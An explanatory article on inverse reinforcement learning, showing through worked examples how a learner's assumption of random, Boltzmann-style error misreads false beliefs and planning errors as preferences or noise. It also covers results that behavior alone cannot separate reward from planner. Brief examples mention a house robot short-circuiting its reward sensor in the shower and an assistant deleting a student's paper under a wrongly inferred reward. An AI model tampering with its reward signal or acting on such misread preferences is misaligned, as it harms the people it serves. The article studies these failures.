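# When false beliefs and planning errors are mistaken for random noise in reward inference

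## Reading a reward from behavior, and the assumption that errors are random

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. A program called the learner observes a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or another program. The learner then looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the demonstrator wants it. Engineers use IRL when a reward is hard to specify by hand. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is a model of route preferences that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Since nobody acts perfectly, the learner also needs a model of mistakes. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator picks good actions most of the time and errs at random.

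People's errors are often systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student most likely wanted to finish on time but misjudged how long the work would take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who took the behavior at face value would instead conclude that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines.

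An observer who assumes that the student's timing is random error cannot reach that answer, because the observer cannot tell a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Choosing the wrong systematic explanation can also do harm. An observer who blamed a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

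### States, actions and values

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices. At each step the world is in a state s, which for the student could be the number of days left and pages written. The student takes an action a, such as writing this evening or going out. The dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′. For example, an evening's work might produce three pages with probability 0.3 and one page with probability 0.7. The reward r(s,a) is how much the student likes taking that action in that state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the student takes each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now.

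The value Q(s,a) is the worth of an action with its consequences included. For someone who will choose perfectly from then on, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Q is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Going out tonight can easily have the higher r but the lower Q.

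In the literature, the planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the demonstrator's beliefs, biases and skill. Shah and colleagues write the planner as a function of both the real world and the reward, so false beliefs about the world are part of that function. The learner observes only the policy, or a sample of actions from it. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behavior, so the learner must assume something about the planner to infer the reward.

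### The Boltzmann model

The most common assumption is the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives the probability of each action. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the choices become closer to optimal.

Suppose writing tonight is worth 2 to the student and going out is worth 1. The odds in favor of writing are then exp(β × 1). With β = 1 they are about 2.7 to 1, so the student goes out on 27% of such evenings. With β = 3 they are about 20 to 1, and the student goes out on only 5%. If the gap in value grows from 1 to 3 as the deadline approaches, the student goes out on 5% of evenings with β = 1 and on roughly one evening in 8,100 with β = 3.

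Behavior depends only on the product of β and the gap. A student with β = 1 and a gap of 3 behaves like one with β = 3 and a gap of 1, so a single such choice can't separate the size of the reward from the level of noise. This is why notation varies. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write α for the noise parameter. Rawat and Rust instead divide by a noise scale σ and use β for the discount factor. Shah and colleagues omit the parameter, which amounts to absorbing it into the reward.

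To infer a reward from observed actions, the learner computes Q for each candidate reward, uses Q to find the probability of each action, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then keeps the reward with the highest product or, in the Bayesian version, weights each product by how plausible the candidate was beforehand.

There is a further choice to make, about what value to put on the next state when the demonstrator's later choices will be noisy too. Take a next state with two actions worth 2 and 1, and β = 1. The Bellman equation above assigns it 2, as if the demonstrator will certainly choose well. Evans and colleagues let an agent without biases average over its own noisy choices, which gives 1.73. Maximum causal entropy IRL, currently the most popular form of IRL according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses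 the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here E is the average over next states, and the reward is already multiplied by β. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. In the example it equals 2.31, which is more than the best action is worth, because this demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a choice is spread over the options. The noisy choice has an average value of 1.73 and an entropy of 0.58, which add up to 2.31. With β written out, V(s) is (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a)), which approaches the ordinary maximum as β grows.

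### Where the assumption came from

The formula is older than IRL. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) traces it to Luce's 1959 work on choice. In economics it belongs to the random utility models of McFadden (1973), which Rust (1987) extended from single choices to sequences.

In the economists' version, nobody makes a mistake. Besides its ordinary reward, each action carries a shock ε(a) that the person knows about and the observer does not, such as an old friend being in town or the student having a headache. The person always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values) with scale σ, the observer sees choice probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ, and Q obeys the soft Bellman equation.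 Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus equals the expected value of the shocks. They find this more plausible than the usual IRL account, since it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

So the 27% of evenings on which the student goes out may be lapses, or the student may have had a good reason that the observer missed. β measures the student's unreliability in the first case and the observer's ignorance in the second. The difference matters to anyone building an assistant, because it helps to correct a lapse but not to override a good reason. Neither reading covers a student who is wrong about how long papers take. Economists commonly rule out such mistakes by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

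Cognitive scientists arrived at the same formula while trying to explain how people infer goals from movements, such as those of an animated mouse running through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) proposed that observers invert a model of planning, and used exp(βQ) as a "soft" principle of rationality. From the start, the noise term was meant to allow for both suboptimal planning and unexplained deviations from the direct path. In the experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the model's agents see their whole environment, so their beliefs are correct by construction. The paper presents this as a special case of a more general scheme in which beliefs can differ from the world.

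*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) was the turning point in machine learning. It used noisy GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Earlier methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior beats every alternative, so they struggle when the drivers are imperfect and no such reward exists. Ziebart and colleagues instead required the model to match the drivers' average use of road features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Of the probability distributions over routes that meet this requirement, they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no further preferences. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

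Spreading the noise over whole routes, rather than applying it at each junction, changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose one branch of a fork leads straight to the destination and the other splits in two, giving three equally good routes. Applying the Boltzmann formula at each junction with ordinary Q values gives the direct route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. (The soft Bellman equation does too, since a branch with two good continuations has a soft value higher by log 2.) On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the maximum entropy model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, a modest gain over 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%.

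The method spread largely because it is convenient. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the dynamics are deterministic, the fitting problem has no misleading local optima, and each update just compares the demonstrator's feature totals with the model's. The noise also gives every possible set of demonstrations some probability, as Gleave and Toyer point out, so one strange action cannot rule out a reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the same assumption as the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of outputs. Developers there also typically fix a single β, which treats every departure from the person's true reward as uniform noise.

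### Four sources of a bad action

Calling all of these departures noise lumps together at least four different things.

- **Random slips.** The student means to save the draft and closes the file.
- **False beliefs about the current state.** The student thinks the paper is due on Friday when it is due on Wednesday. Forgetting can produce such beliefs, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) models irrational-looking behavior as the result of imperfect memory in an agent that does know the dynamics.
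- **False beliefs about the dynamics.** The student knows the date and the page count but expects three pages an evening and gets one. This is the planning fallacy of the original example.
- **Faulty planning.** The student may know all the facts and look only two days ahead. Or the student may be time-inconsistent, planning in the morning to write all evening and abandoning the plan when the evening comes.

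The distinction between the two kinds of false belief is partly a modeling choice, since one can treat an unknown rate of progress as part of the state. Slips are more clearly distinct from the other errors. When a competent planner computes Q from the real state and dynamics, the Boltzmann model represents only slips, because of two properties of its formula.

One assumption is independence, meaning that, given the current state, earlier actions carry no information about the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Suppose the model assigns A a 10% chance each morning. Four days of A then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and with the reward held fixed, the model still assigns A only a 10% chance on the fifth day. Most people would bet on A. Persistence doesn't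 prove that the walker is making a mistake, since there may be a good bakery on route A, but mistakes that come from a belief or a habit persist because the belief or habit is still there the next morning.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead applied the exponential formula to entire policies, so that in their model a person who deviates once is likely to deviate the same way again. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this predicted real people's actions far better than the Boltzmann model, which in some environments was no better than a random baseline. These tests are evidence that people's deviations are consistent over time, but they don't measure how wrong an inferred reward would be, because the reward was known in advance.

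The other property is that errors become rarer as they become more serious. In the earlier example, tripling the gap in value took the more careful student from one evening out in 20 to one in 8,100. That is plausible for slips, since people take more care when more is at stake, but much less plausible for errors caused by a false belief, because the person does not see what they stand to lose. A student who wrongly expects to write three pages an evening will start too late for a class essay and may start too late for a thesis. Errors caused by faulty planning can be just as insensitive to the stakes. Evans and colleagues mention the person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. That person considers the error serious but still makes it daily. A Boltzmann learner can treat this behavior as likely only by lowering β until the smoker seems to choose almost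 at random, or by inferring that the smoker wants to smoke.

Reward inference can account for false beliefs and planning errors and still use the exponential formula. Evans and colleagues do this by filling the exponent with the values the agent itself would compute, given its own beliefs and its own way of discounting the future. The noise parameter then accounts only for slips. The trouble comes from the more common practice of using the values of a well-informed and competent planner, whoever the demonstrator is.

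## A worked calculation: how a false belief ends up in the reward or in the noise

If a learner assumes that every demonstrator has true beliefs and plans competently, it can explain behavior caused by a false belief only by adjusting its estimate of the reward or of the rationality parameter β. The three examples below show when the false belief affects each estimate. They are invented and small enough to check by hand.

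All three rely on the form the Boltzmann model takes when there are just two options, A and B:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β × (Q(A) − Q(B))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If someone takes A 88% of the time, the left side is 2, so the learner infers that β times the difference in value is 2.

### Two closed boxes

Suppose a demonstrator with β = 2 prefers apples to pears by 1 unit. One of two closed boxes holds an apple and the other a pear, but the demonstrator mistakes each box for the other and keeps making this mistake from one choice to the next. They pick the box they think holds the apple with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, so they get a pear 88% of the time.

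The learner knows what is in the boxes and assumes that the demonstrator knows too. It sees log odds of 2 in favor of pears. If it also knows that β is 2, it infers that pears are better by 1 unit. This is the exact opposite of the truth, because all of the false belief has gone into the inferred reward. The model still fits perfectly, predicting pears 88% of the time, which is how often the demonstrator takes them.

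Now suppose a quarter of the choices are between open boxes, where the demonstrator can see the fruit and takes the pear only 12% of the time. Overall, they take pears in 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 12% = 69% of choices. The learner does not distinguish open from closed boxes, so it fits one number to all the choices and gets β × (pears − apples) = 0.80. With β fixed at 2, it infers a weak preference for pears, of 0.40 units. If it instead fixes the size of the preference at 1 unit and estimates β, it still infers a preference for pears, and its estimate of β, 0.80, also makes the demonstrator seem more erratic than they are.

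The answer depends heavily on the mix of boxes:

| Share of choices with open boxes | Pears taken | Inferred β × (pears − apples) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 2.00 |
| One in ten | 80% | 1.42 |
| A quarter | 69% | 0.80 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 31% | −0.80 |
| All | 12% | −2.00 |

The true value is −2 in every row. When there are equal numbers of open and closed boxes, the learner infers that the demonstrator is indifferent or chooses at random, even though the demonstrator has a firm preference and consistently acts on it.

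In the row for three quarters, the learner correctly infers that the person prefers apples. If it fixes the preference at 1 unit, the false belief shows up only as a β of 0.80 instead of 2. This error is milder than a reversed reward, because an assistant relying on the estimate would still hand over apples, but it also distorts what the learner infers from choices that don't involve closed boxes. Suppose the same person chooses between plums and figs in plain view, and the log odds in favor of plums are 1. The real difference in value is 1/2 = 0.5 units, but a learner using the β of 0.80 computes 1/0.80 = 1.25 units and wrongly concludes that this person cares more about plums over figs than about apples over pears.

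### A risky route

In the next example, the false belief is about the dynamics. A demonstrator with β = 1 can try a risky route to a goal worth θ = 6 or take a safe option worth 4. Failing on the risky route is worth 0. The demonstrator believes the route succeeds with probability 0.9, but the real probability is 0.5.

The risky route is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the demonstrator, which is 1.4 more than the safe option, so they take it 80% of the time. (With the correct probability, it would be worth 3, and they would take it 27% of the time.) The learner is given the real probability, the safe option's value and β. It solves 0.5θ − 4 = 1.4 and gets θ = 10.8, which is 6 × 0.9/0.5. Because the demonstrator is overconfident, the learner overestimates how much they want the goal. An assistant planning with this reward would take the risky route every time and give the demonstrator an average of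 3 instead of the 4 they would get from the safe option.

Suppose instead that the goal is a cash prize, so the learner knows that θ is 6 and has to estimate β. The learner calculates that the risky route is worth 3, yet the demonstrator takes this worse option 80% of the time. No positive β can produce that, so the best available fit is β = 0, which treats the demonstrator's choice as a coin toss. The demonstrator's belief and behavior are the same as before. The error has moved from the reward to the noise only because the learner could adjust β but not θ.

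Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) simulated a similar case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their demonstrator crosses a grid where 30% of moves go in an unintended direction, underestimates that risk, and heads for a distant goal when a smaller reward is nearby and safe to reach.

### A planner who looks one step ahead

Planning errors can end up in the inferred reward in the same way. A demonstrator with β = 2 can take 1 unit of reward now, or get nothing now and 10 units at the next step. They consider only the immediate reward, so they compare 1 with 0 and take the 1 unit 88% of the time.

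The learner assumes a planner who sees the later reward. Since it knows β, it solves 2 × (1 − x) = 2, where x is the value of the later reward, and concludes that x = 0. It would reach the same conclusion if the later reward were actually 1,000, because the demonstrator's behavior doesn't depend on it. For the same reason, a learner that knew about the short horizon would learn nothing about x from these choices. It would correctly keep its initial estimate instead of becoming confident that x = 0.

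*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A Boltzmann learner with a long horizon can explain that path only if the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one. Chan and colleagues measured in simulation how harmful such mistakes are across many biases.

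The error can also move from the reward to the noise as observations come in. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and the learner has to infer the reward R she gets for completing it. An optimal planner would either work on the first day or never, since finishing early is slightly better. They ran a learner that assumed optimal planning with an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, this learner assigned very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had been before the first day, because the learner now fit the whole sequence with high noise.

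The first learner therefore assigned high probability to the wrong conclusion for most of the nine days, then ended up highly uncertain. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might overweight the present (hyperbolic discounting), never assigned high probability to her not caring.

A learner can make both errors at once. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. Their model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Their model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

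### Why more data does not help

It is tempting to hope that such errors would wash out with enough observations. They do not, and the reason applies well beyond these examples. It involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a model's probabilities Q match the real probabilities P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

This is the average log probability that the real distribution gives to each observation, minus the average log probability that the model gives to it. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of 1 nat means a likelihood ratio of e, or about 2.7.

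A maximum-likelihood learner picks the parameters with the highest average log probability over the data. As the data grow, that average approaches its expected value under the real behavior, which equals a constant minus D(P‖Q). The constant depends only on how the demonstrator acts, so maximizing the likelihood comes to the same thing as minimizing the KL divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the result: when the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the parameters closest to the real behavior in KL divergence, provided that there is a single closest point and that some technical conditions hold. For those conditions the notes refer to Halbert White's paper on misspecified models in Econometrica (1982). (Where β and the reward are both free, as in the fruit example, only their product has a single closest value, so only the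 product converges.)

In the fruit example with a quarter of the boxes open, the KL divergence, averaged over the two kinds of choice, is 0.25 nats at the learner's estimate of 0.80. At the true preference of −2 it is 1.14 nats, because the learner then predicts apples from the closed boxes but repeatedly observes pears. The true preference therefore fits much worse than the false estimate, and more choices add to the evidence against it.

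The learner's usual 95% interval around 0.80 still narrows with more data, from about 0.38 to 1.23 after 100 choices to 0.76 to 0.84 after 10,000. The Stanford notes describe the sandwich estimator, which corrects the formula for an estimate's spread when the model is wrong, but the interval stays centered on the same wrong number.

Bayesian learners have the same problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the points that minimize the KL divergence among those the prior allows. No number of choices can overturn a prior that rules out false beliefs. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends the standard theorem on the shape of posteriors in large samples to likelihoods that are log-concave but not necessarily smooth, including for misspecified models.

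The value the estimate converges to also depends on which situations the learner observes, as the table of boxes showed. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve. Even with plenty of data, the slope depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover. This differs from overfitting, which comes from having too little data for the model's complexity.

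Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the real distribution of the data. The learner that sees only closed boxes has a well-specified model in this sense, because a preference for pears reproduces the choices perfectly. The model would pass a statistical test of fit even though the inferred reward reverses the true preference.

Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard for the same reason. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. Selecting the more accurate model would then favor the one with the wrong reward, which would keep predicting boring work even after a shortcut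 to the goal became available.

A model that understands the goal may not predict the details of the work any better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect it would, but they point to language modeling, where models that predicted each word from the preceding few did better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good grounds for that structure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes from its theorems that even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

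### What can reveal the false belief

With one more parameter, the fruit learner can represent whether the demonstrator has the contents of the closed boxes right or reversed. When a quarter of the boxes are open, a preference for apples together with a reversed belief predicts 88% pears from closed boxes and 12% from open ones, as observed. The new model recovers the 0.25 nats per choice that the old model never could. Over 20 choices this adds up to about 5.1 nats on average, a likelihood ratio near 160. A learner that initially gave the reversed belief a 1% chance would then typically give it about 62%, and more than 99% after 40 choices. Even when only one pair in ten is open, the ratio after 20 choices is about 13.

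With closed boxes alone, the extra parameter doesn't help the learner identify the preference. "Likes pears and knows where they are" and "likes apples and has the boxes reversed" give identical probabilities for every choice, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how many choices the learner observes. The learner can at least report that the preference is uncertain, which is better than being sure of the wrong one.

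Varying the tasks can expose a false belief that a single task hides, but only if the variation is of the right kind. Changing the value of the safe option doesn't help, because the demonstrator always values the risky route at 0.9 × 6, the learner always values it at 0.5 × 10.8, and both come to 5.4. Adding a second risky route may not help either. If its real chance of success is 0.3 and the demonstrator believes it is 0.54, the demonstrator is overconfident by the same factor as before, and the learner infers 10.8 again.

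A choice that doesn't depend on the false belief does help. When the demonstrator chooses between the goal for certain and a safe option worth 8, it takes the goal 12% of the time, while the learner with θ = 10.8 predicts 94%. For the planner who looks one step ahead, the equivalent test brings the 10 units within view. A demonstrator who took 1 unit when the 10 were out of view will almost always take the 10 once it can see them.

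*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose tasks for a related problem, in which the demonstrator's beliefs are correct but one environment leaves the reward ambiguous. The learner chooses the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates. Some parts of the reward have no effect on behavior under given dynamics, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. The method therefore looks for dynamics under which the poorly known parts do affect behavior. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. The paper's main guarantees assume an expert who plans optimally for whichever dynamics the learner picks. A demonstrator with false beliefs breaks that assumption, and algorithms that infer such beliefs from several tasks have to treat them as a further unknown.

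Even well-chosen variety does not rule out every alternative explanation. The demonstrator would make the same choices from open and closed boxes if they knew all the contents and preferred apples from open boxes and pears from closed ones. That preference seems implausible, and a sensible learner would give it a low prior probability. But the choices alone don't establish that a fruit is worth the same whichever box it comes from, so the learner's designer has to supply that assumption.

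## Proofs that behavior alone cannot separate reward from planner

In the box examples, the learner's designer had to rule out strange preferences by assumption. More data and computing power might not remove the need for such assumptions. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) imagined a learner with unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano considered even this easy version of the problem wide open.

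In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behavior is compatible with any reward, and that some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are nearly as simple as the simplest one. They also conjectured that the sensible explanation is not among the simplest. Much of the case against using simplicity to choose an explanation depends on that conjecture.

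### Any reward fits some planner

In this setup, the learner is given the states, the actions, the dynamics and the person's policy π, which picks one action in each state. (The description of the state can include memory and apparent randomness.) Since π already determines every action, watching the person for longer would add no information. The learner is not told how π decomposes into a planner p and a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behavior if p(R), the policy that the planner returns for R, equals π.

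For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π.

Excluding the planner that returns the observed policy for every reward achieves little, though that planner may look contrived. A person with two states and two actions in each has four possible policies. If the learner considers ten candidate rewards, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 planners, because a planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward. For any given reward, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy, and only one of those 262,144 produces it for every reward. A learner that considers all planners equally likely therefore gives the observed policy a probability of 1/4 under every reward, so its beliefs about the reward do not change.

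In general, the probability of the policy given the reward is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p)

and the learner cannot compute it without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that doesn't know the reward could try to limit the damage by choosing a policy that is tolerable under every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a limit on this strategy from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be faulty. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, a high reading could equally well come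 from a bad state. In reward inference, the person's behavior takes the place of the faulty signal.

The bound concerns regret, the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one. If the assistant follows policy q, its regret under R is

Reg(q,R) = V*_R − V^q_R

where V*_R is the best achievable total reward and V^q_R is the total that q achieves. The theorem states that for every q,

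max_R Reg(q,R) ≥ ½ max_{q′,R} Reg(q′,R)

So whatever the assistant does, some reward makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can achieve under R, and let v be the assistant's total. The assistant's regret under R is M − v. Under −R all totals change sign, so the best possible total is −m, the assistant gets −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever v is, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R, and choosing the R for which it is largest gives the bound.

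Suppose the assistant must book a student's evening for either writing or going out. One reward makes writing worth 1 and going out −1, and a second reward swaps the two values. If the assistant always books writing, its regret is 0 under the first reward and 2 under the second. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 under both, which is half the worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, with an example in which the best the agent can do is alternate between two states and lose half the attainable value.

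This is a worst case over all rewards, however implausible. Everitt and colleagues do not find their version surprising, because the signal has no real connection to the true reward if every fault is possible. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) thought that extending the bound to preferences had not taken much work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their results on simplicity instead.

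### Absurd explanations of one student

Researchers usually get around theorems of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses more weight (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann show why that may fail here by constructing three decompositions, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy.

Suppose the student from the planning-fallacy example goes out while the deadline is far away and works all night when it is near. The table compares the sensible explanation with the three degenerate pairs and a fifth pair that reverses the signs in the sensible one.

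| Decomposition | Planner | Reward | What an assistant would try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, (p, R) | Plans well but underestimates the work | Positive for finishing on time and for sleep | Get the student to start earlier |
| Indifferent, (p_π, 0) | Goes out when the deadline is far and works all night when it is near, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy, (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing the student does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
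| Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing the student does, 0 for anything else | Get the student to do something else in every state |
| Sign-flipped, (−p, −R) | Treats any reward the way p would treat its negative | Negative for finishing on time and for sleep | Make the paper late and keep the student awake |

All five pairs predict the same behavior in every state, so no observation of the student can be evidence for one over another. In the last row, the planner −p returns, for any reward, the policy that p would return for the opposite reward. Given −R, it therefore returns p(R), the student's policy, because the two minus signs cancel.

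One of the NIPS reviewers objected that existing IRL methods also fail to guarantee the true reward and still perform well enough. This is a fair objection for imitation, since a learner that only copies the student can do so even if it infers the wrong reward. The wrong reward matters once an assistant uses it to try to do better than the student, which Christiano sees as the promise of AI. The usual rule that a more accurate model is better doesn't help there, because a perfectly accurate model of the student would also start too late. The learner has to identify which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair."

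### What simplicity can and cannot exclude

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. A common prior based on this measure gives an object of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the weight.

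The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so the results need a condition on the language. Starting from any pair (p, R), a program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy π. It can turn π into the indifferent planner, or into the reward function R_π, which rewards doing what π does. It can also negate both the planner and the reward. A language is c-reasonable if converting a pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or into its sign-flipped version, adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program. In an ordinary language these conversions are short. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

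In such a language, let K be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with the person's behavior. Adding at most c bits to that pair's program makes it run the planner on the reward to obtain π, then convert π into any one of the three degenerate pairs. No compatible pair has complexity below K, so all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the minimum. Flipping the signs of a pair also adds at most c bits, and flipping them again restores the original, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

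The sign-flip result needs no assumption about how complex the sensible pair is. The flipped pair also matches how many engineers describe control problems, as minimizing a cost rather than maximizing a reward. In a language with a built-in cost minimizer, the flipped pair could well be the shorter one. If a learner gives R and −R equal weight, they cancel out and every action has the same expected value.

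But pairs within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all and each absurd pair took 20 bits more, the 2^−K prior would favor the sensible pair over each of them by about a million to one. Both results allow this. The conclusion that simplicity misleads the learner also requires the assumption that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest pair.

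### The conjecture about the sensible explanation

That belief is Conjecture 9. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner-reward pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. They do not define the term formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the whole problem. Their support for the conjecture is therefore mostly qualitative.

One of their arguments is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to give the size of this anchoring bias for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person's shortfall from the best possible behavior is the same in every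 state.

This argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but that falls slightly short of what the conjecture requires, because the policy of a whole person is complex too. A chess program, for example, might consist of a search routine and a rule for scoring positions. A table of its moves in every position would be enormously long, and the shortest description of that table may well be the program itself. Similarly, the sensible pair could be the shortest description of the student's behavior. The information about biases would then add nothing to the length of the description, and a degenerate pair would have to contain the sensible one to reproduce the behavior.

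Their argument from disagreement is a stronger reply to this objection. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible decomposition therefore means choosing among human standards of rationality, which requires information that isn't in the policy, though nobody has measured how many bits.

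Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method for inferring preferences from behavior. This is weaker evidence, because physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that the laws are needlessly complicated.

Christiano's essay gives perhaps the best reason to believe the conjecture. People's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped, and Christiano suspects that the most principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would be something like reproductive success. The shortest program for such a system may have no part that corresponds to what the person wants. A learner that looks for the simplest planner-reward pair might then choose one that is less absurd than the degenerate pairs but still wrong.

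The version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NIPS presented the conjecture as a theorem. A reviewer objected that the theorem assumed that a person's biases contain a lot of information beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was reasonable, but the later version presents the claim as a conjecture.

### Changing the measure or the evidence

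The choice of language can reverse the result. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a specially designed language, the string "0" could stand for the sensible pair while every other pair has a very long description. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, a designer would have to know the sensible pair already to build it into the language.

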